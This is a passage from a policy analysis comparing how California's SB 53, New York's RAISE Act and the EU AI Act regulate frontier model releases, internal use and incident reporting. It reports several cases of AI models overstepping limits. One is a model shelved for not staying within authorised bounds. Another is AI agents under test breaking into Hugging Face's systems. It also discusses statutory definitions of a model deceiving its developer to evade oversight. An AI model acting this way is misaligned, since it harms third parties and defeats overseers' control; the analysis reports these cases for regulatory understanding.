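| Injunctions | Attorney general may seek one | The Act provides only for financial penalties | Dropped |
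| Outside audit and employee protections | None; removed before passage | None | No change |

The amendment also narrowed the definition of "deploy", which in the original Act included a developer's own use of a model, except for training and testing. Under the amended Act, as under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to somebody else. New York replaced a ban that would have covered internal use with reporting duties on that use. Removing the injunction may matter as much as removing the ban, because only an injunction could have stopped a release under the original Act before anyone was harmed.

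### The European Union never proposed a licence

None of the main versions of the EU's AI Act required official approval for general-purpose models. The European Commission's first proposal, in 2021, had no separate rules for them. In June 2023 the European Parliament wanted developers of foundation models to assess and reduce risks and to register their models in an EU database. The final Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, but the provider does not have to wait for an answer.

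The same Act requires some high-risk products, including certain biometric systems, to pass an assessment by an independent certifying body before they go on sale. European legislators therefore did not object to approvals in general, but they chose not to require them for general-purpose AI.

The code of practice went through three drafts, published in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, before the final version in July. The drafts differed in how much risk assessment, outside evaluation and reporting they expected of signatories. None required the consent of the EU's AI Office for a release, and probably none could have, because a voluntary code cannot create a licensing power that the Act does not contain. There is therefore no European equivalent of the two tables above.

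### Whether the new laws replaced licensing

California, New York and the EU had no licence for frontier models that disclosure could replace. Altman, Microsoft and the two senators proposed licensing, mostly to the US federal government, and Congress did not act on the idea. The California and New York legislatures wrote bans on unreasonable risk, which both states later dropped.

New York's deployment ban became law, unlike California's. The original RAISE Act was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law. Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, so that day was 19 March 2026, and she did not sign the amendment setting a later starting date until 27 March. On a literal reading, the ban was in force for eight days, which is too short a time to learn how it would have worked.

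The continuing duties only partly replaced the ban, since some of them were already in the earlier bills. SB 1047 had annual reviews, yearly audits, compliance statements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The original RAISE Act had the annual review and the same deadline. Legislators had meant these duties to work alongside the ban, and several became weaker when the ban was removed. The new duties were transparency reports, summaries of risks from internal use and, in New York, registration.

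The states lost the ability to argue in court that a model was too dangerous to release. Under either ban, a developer could have followed its own safety protocol fully and still have broken the law if the protocol was not good enough. Under the present laws, following even a lenient framework is probably enough to comply. How much this matters depends on whether an attorney general could have proved "unreasonable risk" before a disaster, against a company that knew far more about its model than the state did. That would have been difficult, so the ban was much weaker than a licence, but it gave developers a reason to worry about misjudging the risk.

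## What a developer must do before releasing a model

A developer's duties under current laws depend first on how much computing power it has used for training. The American threshold of 10^26 operations covers the initial run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). Scaffolding and inference compute do not count.

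### Which models the laws cover

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on an initial training run and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning:

7 × 10^25 + 4 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

The total is above 10^26, so SB 53 applies. If the developer instead stops after the initial run and gives the model better tools, a memory and more time to work on each answer, the total stays at 7 × 10^25 and the law does not apply, however much the model improves. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied had a compute-equivalent gain of more than five. With a gain of five, the second model would perform on some tasks like an unenhanced model trained with 3.5 × 10^26 operations, about three times the first model's total.

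Reinforcement learning makes training a model similar to using it. The model spends much of that stage attempting tasks, and each attempt takes the same sort of calculation as answering a user. Since the attempts are part of training, their compute appears to count under the American laws. Developers who improve their models this way will therefore tend to be covered, unlike those who rely on longer thinking after release.

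It also matters who did the training. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute on it to pass the threshold. The duties can therefore begin during training. Suppose one company publishes the weights of the 7 × 10^25 model and a second company adds the 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model seems to qualify as a frontier model, yet on a literal reading neither company is a frontier developer, because neither used enough compute itself. In the EU, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The second company in this example would exceed that share, having used 57%.

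The heavier American duties also depend on revenue, so a company that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train a frontier model without being a large frontier developer. It would owe a basic transparency report and incident reports, but no safety framework and no account of catastrophic risk. Investors' own revenue counts only if they control the company. New York's original Act would have treated such a company differently because it used a test based on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this with the revenue test. A revenue test spares small firms the cost of compliance, but a firm that can pay for 10^26 operations has substantial resources even if its sales are low.

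The EU's threshold is lower. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so both versions of the model in the example pass the threshold on the initial run alone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to count these operations. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A developer that has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. It does not have to count compute used for testing, for experiments that only taught its staff something, or for training a large model whose answers it used to teach a smaller one.

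This last exclusion could matter a good deal, because a small model that has learned from a large one may acquire many of the larger model's abilities while staying under the threshold. The Commission can address this by designating a model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. It can also change the threshold or add other measures, such as benchmarks, without a new Act. Neither state gives its officials a similar power over individual models.

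Developers in the EU must estimate their compute before the large initial training run begins. If they expect to pass the threshold, they then have two weeks to notify the Commission, possibly months before anyone can test the finished model. Their estimates may be off by as much as 30%, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations might really have used 1.17 × 10^25 and passed the threshold without knowing it. For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

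A developer can try to rebut the presumption, but it must supply evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. Its duties continue while the European Commission considers the argument. The developer cannot argue that its safeguards have made a powerful model safe, because the Commission regards such a model as still posing systemic risk, which the developer must assess and reduce.

Compute is only a rough guide to capability. This probably causes few problems at the frontier under the European threshold, because it is low, but the American threshold is high enough that a developer could plausibly build a dangerous model without reaching it.

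### What a safety framework must contain

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's safety framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. the use of national, international and industry standards;
2. the thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
3. the safeguards it applies in response to its assessments;
4. the review of those assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
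5. the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. revisions to the framework, and how the company decides that a modified model needs a new transparency report;
7. the protection of unreleased model weights from theft or tampering;
8. the handling of critical safety incidents;
9. the internal management that makes sure staff follow all this;
10. the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

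A developer could cover every item and still set itself a low standard. One developer might treat a model as dangerous if it gives a chemistry graduate any real help making a nerve agent. Another might do so only if the model can guide a complete beginner through the whole process. Both would have defined a threshold, as the second item requires, and SB 53 gives the state no way to reject the laxer one.

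New York's list is the same, and Morrison Foerster describe the two laws' required frameworks as identical, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" the ten subjects, while the amended Act published by the New York State Senate requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. If a developer wrote only that it evaluates cyber risks by appropriate methods before each release, its framework would mention the subject but hardly describe anything in detail. New York's attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and could argue that a vague framework is not one.

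Most companies will probably write one framework for both states, so New York's stricter wording may also improve what Californians can read. That wording will not make the standards stricter, since a developer can describe a lax threshold in detail. The Act also does not define "in detail". According to The Paypers, a new state research centre at Binghamton University will help the office that runs the Act to review companies' frameworks. Expert reviewers should make it harder for companies to be vague, but the Act does not make a framework's validity depend on their approval.

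*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out a more demanding framework for companies that sign the EU code. The framework must be "state-of-the-art" and explain how the company will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. For most risks, the company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Otherwise, the framework could become useless as models improved, because a model that had passed every tier would trigger nothing further. The company must also describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier.

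When the company compares a model with its tiers, it has to leave a safety margin. The margin must allow for improvements after the assessment, for tests that failed to bring out everything the model could do, and for safeguards that users manage to defeat. The code gives no formula, but a simple case shows how a margin might work. Suppose a company's next tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks, and the model completes 35% in testing. The company thinks that better scaffolding could later add 10 percentage points, and that its testers may have missed another 10:

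35 + 10 + 10 = 55

With the margin added, the company should treat the model as having reached the tier and put the matching safeguards in place before release. If the company had allowed a margin of only 5 points in all, the total would be 40 and the model would stay in the lower tier. The result therefore depends on the size of the margin, which the company chooses, although it must be "appropriate" and the company must explain it to the AI Office.

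The margin serves much the same purpose as the safety buffer that Davidson and colleagues proposed. The American laws do not require one. A developer in California that includes a buffer in its framework must respect it, but it may leave the buffer out and judge a model on its raw test results.

The European framework must also contain forecasts. For each risk that has tiers, the company estimates when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and it must state its assumptions. Officials can use these forecasts to judge roughly when they will need to understand a new danger. Forecasts also make it awkward for a company to claim it had no time to prepare safeguards for a capability it predicted a year earlier.

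The forecasts will often be poor, judging by how hard it is to predict particular capabilities. A company that honestly expects to reach the next tier in six months to four years has met the requirement but told others little. Still, such a wide range is evidence that the company cannot rule out an early arrival, and having said so, it should find a thin safety margin harder to justify.

A signatory must complete its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. If it uses all the time allowed before release, the Office receives the framework about a week before the model goes on the market.

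### The American transparency report

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a model. The report gives only basic information that a reader could find on an ordinary product page: the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

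Large developers must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, report how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow their framework for that model. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that AI companies often publish with a new model. They may remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

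The law does not require any particular test. A large developer must summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, so the framework also determines how much it has to report. There is no waiting period, so a company can publish a 200-page system card at the moment it releases the model, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand. The report is more useful after release, when researchers can compare its claims with how the model behaves. The penalty for misleading claims does not apply if the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

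The definitions of "deployment" and "substantially modified" affect when a report is due. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it is not deployment, so a company can have it tested before writing the report. Giving it to a small group of paying customers normally counts as deployment, even before the general public has access. A substantially modified model needs a new report, but SB 53 leaves the meaning of that phrase to the developer's own framework, so a company that defines it narrowly will have to write fewer reports. For example, it might decide that adding new tools does not count as modifying the model, even if they make it far more capable.

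### The European assessment and Measure 4.2

A signatory of the EU code must identify its model's systemic risks, analyse each one through testing and other evidence, and determine whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process from the beginning. It can reuse earlier work that still applies, but it must finish the process before it puts the model on the market.

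The company then writes the Model Report. Samwald and colleagues ask for much more in this report than either American law does. The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and under what conditions the justification would fail. It must describe who decided to go ahead and whether outsiders influenced the decision. It must also supply all the test results that help explain the risks, an account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

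Sample test transcripts are worth requiring because a table of scores shows only how often a model failed. A transcript may show that it failed because a tool was broken, or that it nearly succeeded, so officials can judge for themselves whether the tests brought out what the model could do. The company must also compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk at full capability, so that the AI Office can see how much depends on the safeguards working.

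The company must normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time it releases the model. The company may submit the report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim report and the Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The interim report must contain the reasons for going ahead with the release and any important changes in the wider risks, but it need not contain the test results or the reports of outside evaluators. The Office could receive the company's conclusion on the day of release and the evidence for it three weeks later. That is tolerable if the Office's job is to correct mistakes afterwards, but a licensing authority could not work that way because it would have to decide before seeing the evidence.

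Under Measure 4.2 of the code, a company may proceed only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. The rule covers the company's own use of the model as well as its sale. The company also may not proceed if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable. In the example of the cyberattack tasks, a company that expected a known technique to take its model over the limit next month could not release it today, even though the model was still below the limit.

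Measure 4.2 comes close to the bans on unreasonable risk that California and New York dropped, though it is weaker. Those bans would have let a court overrule the developer's judgement of the risk, but under Measure 4.2 the developer decides, using criteria it wrote itself. The measure is still much stronger than a promise to follow one's own rules, because the criteria must be appropriate and the developer must show that following them keeps the risks acceptable. The AI Office can dispute this, whereas an American attorney general who thinks a framework too lenient has no comparable requirement to cite.

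How much stronger will depend on whether the Office is willing to tell a company that its idea of acceptable risk is wrong. The field has few agreed standards, and the company will usually have better data and a larger staff than the Office.

### New York's filing requirement

Section 1428 of the RAISE Act is the American provision that looks most like a licence. It requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they operate in New York and to pay a share of the state's costs of running the Act. New York will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Morrison Foerster notes that California has no counterpart to this provision.

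The filing could arguably become a licence. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and the office may also consider new reporting rules that would help safety. The office could perhaps demand test results in the filing, treat an incomplete filing as no filing, and so keep a model out of the state.

The text gives this argument little support. The items it lists are only identifying details, and a court would probably read the general phrase in light of them. Even if the office could ask for test results, it would have no ground to reject a complete filing over alarming results. The penalty of $1,000 a day is also too small to act as a barrier, though a company might fear the embarrassment more than the fine. A company that never filed would owe $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue at which the rule applies.

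### No official finding of safety

The table places each duty on the scale from licence to disclosure.

| Duty | Who must meet it | Who judges the danger before release | Nearest instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework (California, New York) | Large frontier developers | The developer | Commitment to its own rules |
| Publish a transparency report (California, New York) | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | The developer | Disclosure |
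| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs (New York) | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Registration |
| Notify the Commission (EU) | Providers of models above 10^25 operations | Nobody | Registration |
| Complete an assessment and obey Measure 4.2 (EU) | Signatories of the code | The developer | Commitment to its own rules, with some outside standards |
| Provide a Model Report (EU) | Signatories of the code | The developer | Disclosure to a regulator |

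A developer can meet all of these duties without any official concluding that its model is safe. The European Commission makes a finding about risk before release in one situation, when a developer contests the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. If the developer wins, the Commission has in effect accepted that the model is not among the most dangerous. But the finding only determines whether the developer has extra duties, and a developer that loses may still sell the model.

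In practice, officials may have more influence over a release than their formal powers suggest. The AI Office encourages companies to cooperate with it informally while training their models. A company that hears serious objections at that stage might well delay the release, knowing that the Commission can later order measures, including a recall. This informal pressure could prevent some bad releases, but it could also be inconsistent and hard for outsiders to see, and a determined company could release its model anyway.

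### How firm a developer's own rules are

Because there is no official decision before release, much depends on whether companies follow their own rules when doing so is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic provided some evidence of this in 2026, and it is mixed.

OpenAI restricted access to one model's capabilities and later shelved another model. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that on 1 September the company announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and two days later began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. At the end of the month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the company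 had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI must have given something up by making these decisions, and no American official could have ordered them under SB 53. They show that a developer sometimes imposes real limits on itself, but they are weaker evidence that the law makes it do so. After a summer of security incidents, OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to be careful, including its reputation and its customers' trust. OpenAI also decides when to relax the limits on Astra. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it said it planned to give more people access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

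A better test would be a case where a company wanted to release a model in violation of its own framework. OpenAI's launch of the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, which allegedly violated the company's framework, is closer to such a test.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public account of how it handles severe risks, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is understandable, because a pause by one company achieves less if its rivals carry on. But the pledge was meant for situations in which stopping would hurt the company, and at the frontier those will usually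 involve a close competitor.

SB 53, which had been in force for less than two months, permits changes of this kind. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing, and "our competitors would overtake us" might be enough. New York's rule will be the same. A company may also keep a voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes under the law, and it can drop a promise that appears only in that policy without triggering the 30-day rule.

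A company could weaken its framework, release a model under the new rules the next day, and publish the change four weeks later. This would be legally risky. The company must publish a transparency report with the model, summarising the assessments it made under its framework, and that report could be misleading if it implied that the old rules still applied. The attorney general could also argue that the published framework binds the company until it publishes another. Companies therefore probably have less room to do this than the 30-day limit suggests, though the statute would be clearer if it required them to publish a change before releasing a model under it.

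The EU code is stricter than SB 53 about changes to a company's framework. A signatory has to record how and why it changed the framework, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of adopting it. The new version must still be state-of-the-art and keep the risks acceptable. A company that dropped a promise to pause would therefore have to show that its remaining safeguards were good enough, while SB 53 would only require it to explain the change.

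There is a reasonable case for letting companies change their rules freely. Knowledge of these risks is improving, and some early promises will turn out to be pointless or badly aimed. If the law made every promise permanent, companies would promise very little. A legislature could deal with much of this by letting developers tighten a rule at once but requiring, say, 60 days' public notice before they weaken one. That would prevent a company from changing its rules for the sake of a launch already under way, and leave it free to learn from experience.

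Even with a notice period, the developer would still decide how cautious its original framework is. Changing that would require a legal minimum standard for frameworks, which SB 53 lacks. California may be moving towards one. Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported that on 18 November the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards for AI.

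## Duties after release and for models used only inside the company

Once a model is on the market, the EU code requires its developer to assess it again if its abilities or uses change materially. California and New York require a new public report only when the developer releases what it considers a substantially modified version. A model can improve without being retrained, and a material improvement of this kind would require a new assessment under the EU code but might not require a new report in either state.

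### Lighter tests and monitoring in the EU code

METR, which tests AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for developers to adapt. The framework quotes European Commission guidelines that treat everything a company builds from the same large training run as one model, before and after release. An updated version is therefore legally the same model, even under a new name, and the company has to keep its assessment of that model up to date.

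Measure 1.2 of the code by Samwald and colleagues sets out two levels of testing. The company does the full assessment before release and repeats it after certain changes. In between, it runs lighter tests at "trigger points", which it chooses and must justify in its safety framework. It might test the model on fixed dates, at each stage of development, when more people get access, or when the model receives new tools or more inference compute. If the results are worrying, the company must look more closely and may have to repeat the full assessment.

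METR's sample framework includes a light test each time the model's effective compute doubles. Effective compute measures training compute but also counts better methods. Other triggers include the end of each post-training phase, the addition of new tools, and a plan to have the model run significant internal operations. The sample does not list inference compute as a trigger, and the code mentions it only as an example. A developer that copied METR's list could let its model think for ten times as long without a light test, unless the developer noticed the improvement on a benchmark, which is another trigger. The code requires a framework to be state-of-the-art, and METR does not believe that its sample meets that standard.

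Light tests can be automated and cheap enough to run often, but they do not have to meet the code's standards for full evaluations, which cover elicitation. A company might give its model a planning tool and then run a light test of multiple-choice questions. The score would hardly change, and the company would see no reason for a full assessment. The AI Office can question the company's choice of trigger points, but a test run at the right time can still miss a change in the model's capabilities.

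Under Measure 3.5, the company must also monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. If the company sells a product built on the model, it has to monitor the model inside that product. The code suggests collecting user reports, paying people who find flaws, and searching software repositories, known malware and online forums for signs of how people use the model. Such searches could reveal scaffolding that the company's testers had not thought of.

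The company must normally give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market. Evaluators also get the version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do for a user who got around its refusals. They get the model's written reasoning too, where it is available. The company cannot train on evaluators' tests without their permission, and it cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can usually delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days.

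These protections are valuable because evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill have a reason to keep quiet about bad results. But the company still selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish, and the code does not specify how many evaluators are adequate.

### When the company must update its Model Report

In the Model Report, the company argues that the model's risks are acceptable. Measure 7.6 requires the company to update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this argument. Examples include a material change in the model's abilities through further post-training, new tools or more inference compute. Other possible grounds are a change in how people use the model, a better testing method that casts doubt on the old results, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or another company's similar model.

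The company also partly decides what triggers an update, because it has to update the report if one of the conditions for failure it listed in the original occurs.

The deadline depends on whether the company made the change itself. If it deliberately changes the model and puts the change on the market, it must first finish a full assessment and the updated report. In other cases it has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. The company must send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of the company's final approval, unless it qualifies for the same 15-day extension as for an original report. The company therefore assesses a major upgrade itself before selling it, but customers may be using the upgrade before the Office has read the result.

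Even if none of these grounds arises, the company must give the Office an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. There are three exceptions:

1. The model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report. Affordances are what its tools and surroundings allow it to do.
2. The company will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month.
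3. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk.

The exception for an unchanged model is only as reliable as the company's monitoring, because a company that has not looked for better scaffolding may sincerely believe that nothing has changed.

The exception for an upcoming release is reasonable because the new model needs its own report, but the old model may stay on sale for years. Once it is no longer among the company's most capable models, the updates every six months stop, even though users can keep finding better ways to use it. The company must still update the report if it learns of a material change.

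A company can use the safety comparison only if it foresees no materially different way for the model to cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and have no known features that would make it materially riskier. The code's comparison is between single versions, so a company may be able to use the version it last assessed as the reference. A model that was on the market before the code was published can also be the reference, even if it never went through the full assessment, provided the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

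### What counts as a substantial modification

California and New York both leave large developers to explain in their frameworks when a model is "substantially modified" and so needs a new transparency report.

Neither statute sets a timetable for retesting released models. The yearly review covers the developer's framework, and a company could complete it without running any new tests. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticises SB 53 for not requiring continuous validation or monitoring of "drift" (changes in a model's behaviour over time). The criticism is fair, although a large developer that promises repeat testing in its framework must carry it out.

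Smaller frontier developers do not have to write a framework, so nothing defines what counts as a substantial modification of their models. This gap probably does little harm, because their transparency reports do not have to discuss catastrophic risk.

A state attorney general might challenge a large developer's definition if it excluded almost everything. The statute requires the developer to explain how it applies the words "substantially modified", which arguably doesn't allow it to make them meaningless. It is less clear whether adding a new tool could count as a substantial modification. The text of SB 53 reproduced by AGORA defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", which seems broad enough to include software around the weights. But the law's compute threshold doesn't count scaffolding, which suggests that the legislature was thinking mainly of changes to the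 weights. A developer that left tools out of its definition would therefore have a reasonable defence.

The ban on misleading statements may help a little. If a developer kept advertising a reassuring test result after learning that new scaffolding had doubled the model's score, the attorney general could argue that the advertisement had become misleading about catastrophic risk. The attorney general would have a weaker case if the developer merely left its old transparency report online, since the report was accurate when published.

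### Summaries of the risks from internal use

A company may have a stronger model than the one it sells, and may use it internally to write software or develop the next model. If that model evades the company's monitoring, it could do harm before any customer has seen it. The American laws do not treat internal use as deployment, so they do not require a transparency report for it. Large developers must instead send officials a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use.

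In California the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York it will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services. Companies normally send it every three months. A company in California can choose another "reasonable schedule" and inform the state in writing. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a company to get the office's agreement to a different schedule. If a company wanted to report only once a year, New York could refuse, while California would have to argue that the schedule was unreasonable.

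The word "any" weakens the duty, since a company that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise. Its framework must describe how it assesses internal risks, so it cannot ignore them, but it decides how often to assess them. The summary also does not have to arrive before the company starts using the model. Suppose a company sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter. It starts using a stronger model on 1 April and finishes assessing it two weeks later. California might not receive the summary until 30 June, 90 days after use began.

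Both states keep the summaries confidential. California must limit access to staff with a "specific need to know", and it exempts the summaries from its public records law. Confidentiality makes sense because a summary might describe an unreleased model's abilities or a weakness in the company's monitoring, which would be useful to competitors and attackers. Companies would also probably write less candidly for publication. But confidentiality prevents independent researchers from checking whether an assessment was any good, and the officials who receive the summaries may lack the expertise to judge.

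New York's officials may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's statute expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' reports, but that provision omits internal-use summaries, so it is unclear how far officials could share them. New York's annual report, which starts in 2028, may also include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so the public could learn general lessons from the summaries.

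New York seems to have made a small mistake when it adapted California's text. Its confidentiality clause refers to summaries submitted under section 1421, but the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error.

Some internal models may also fall outside the RAISE Act entirely. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the Act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a company built a model in California and let only its staff there use it, New York might not be able to require a summary. If employees in the company's Manhattan office used the model too, the Act would probably apply.

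### One model through five changes

Suppose a large developer that has signed the EU code releases its most capable model in Europe, California and New York on 1 February 2027, when all three sets of rules are in force. Each event in the table then makes the model materially more capable. The developer offers the first three changes to its customers.

| Event | EU code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
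| The developer updates the model with more reinforcement learning | Full assessment and updated Model Report before the update goes on sale. The AI Office gets the report within five business days of its approval. | New transparency report by release, if the framework counts the update as substantial. The public can read it. | As in California |
| The developer adds a new agent tool | As for the first event | New transparency report by release, but only if the framework counts tools. Otherwise the developer need not tell anyone. | As in California |
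| The developer offers ten times as much inference compute | As for the first event | New transparency report by release, but only if the framework counts inference compute. Otherwise the developer need not tell anyone. | As in California |
| An outsider builds better scaffolding | Full assessment and updated Model Report within a reasonable time after the developer finds out. The AI Office gets the report within five business days of its approval. | No new transparency report. The developer need not tell anyone. | As in California |
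| The developer uses a stronger version only internally | The developer must find the risks acceptable. If the version comes from the same training run, it must also update the Model Report within a reasonable time, and the AI Office gets the update. | Summary of any risk assessment at the next scheduled date, normally within three months. The Office of Emergency Services gets it in confidence. | Summary every three months or on an agreed schedule. The state's AI office gets it in confidence and may inform other authorities. |

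The American and European rules are most similar for the reinforcement-learning update. A developer would struggle to argue that a large gain from retraining was not a substantial modification. The public in California might even learn more than the public in Europe, because an American transparency report is always public, while signatories of the code publish summaries only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

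Whether added tools or inference compute require a new American report depends largely on how the developer's framework defines a substantial modification. If the definition is a certain amount of extra training, neither change would require one. Extra inference compute is easier to leave out, since the developer may change only a limit on how long the model can think. The code lists both changes as possible grounds for an update, so the developer could not exclude them simply because the weights were the same.

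Outside scaffolding is the hardest case, because the developer has released nothing new. Under the American laws, the outsider has no duties either, since it did not train the model. Suppose the developer's next risk tier starts when a model completes 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks. At release the model completed 20%, and the developer allowed a safety margin of 20 percentage points:

20 + 20 = 40

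The model was therefore below the tier. The outsider's scaffolding then raises its score to 38%. The developer might argue that it had already allowed for this gain, as 38 is still less than 40. But it has now used up nearly all of its margin, and people may go on improving the scaffolding. If it applies the same margin to the new score, the total is:

38 + 20 = 58

The developer should now treat the model as having reached the tier, and either add the matching safeguards or restrict the model. The code supports this second calculation because the margin must allow for improvements after the latest assessment. A developer in California with the same 50% threshold but no margin in its framework could retest the model, get 38%, and do nothing.

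In Europe, a developer's duties for the version used only inside the company depend on which training run produced it. The Model Report must describe versions in use as well as those on sale, so if the stronger version came from the same large training run, the developer seems to have to update the report, though not before internal use begins. If the version came from a new training run, it is a separate model, and no Model Report is due until the developer puts it on the market. The developer must still run light tests and judge the risks acceptable before using it.

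The AI Office may get some warning even then. Each Model Report must outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. This outline gives the Office a reason to ask questions, but it is much less informative than test results.

### What companies have disclosed

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its safety framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. A company that uses one document for both could treat a modification as substantial under SB 53 whenever the EU code requires a new full assessment, since it would already have done most of the work for the SB 53 report. But SB 53 doesn't require this, and the company could put a broad European test and a narrow Californian one in the same document.

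Anthropic announced its framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. The announcement also proposes a federal law under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified", but it does not define substantial modification for either law. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex, which Fortune (2026) attributes to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, does not help define the phrase either.

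The public also cannot easily tell whether companies are sending their internal-use summaries. California has opened a secure portal for them, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains what large developers must submit but does not give the number of submissions. SB 53 does not require the state to publish that number, because the annual report from the Office of Emergency Services covers only safety incidents. Updated Model Reports are also hard to track, because they go to the AI Office and companies do not always have to publish a summary.

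*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions to discover violations. That seems right for released models, where a journalist might notice that a product has improved sharply without a new transparency report. For internal models, the Office of Emergency Services can tell when a summary is late because it knows the company's schedule. It would have much more trouble noticing an omission, and would probably need an employee to report it.

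## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Officials should learn from incident reports about failures that a company might prefer to keep quiet. How much they learn depends largely on which events legally count as incidents. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A California official later said that the state's law had not required a report.

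### Definitions and deadlines

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
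4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

New York copied this list into the amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate's *A. 9449* shows. Illinois's SB 315 closely tracks both states' definitions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

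The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice sets a deadline in days for each type of harm. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal, lists the deadlines. Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some medical or biometric products, have a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the Act. The European Commission (2025) has published draft guidance on that duty.

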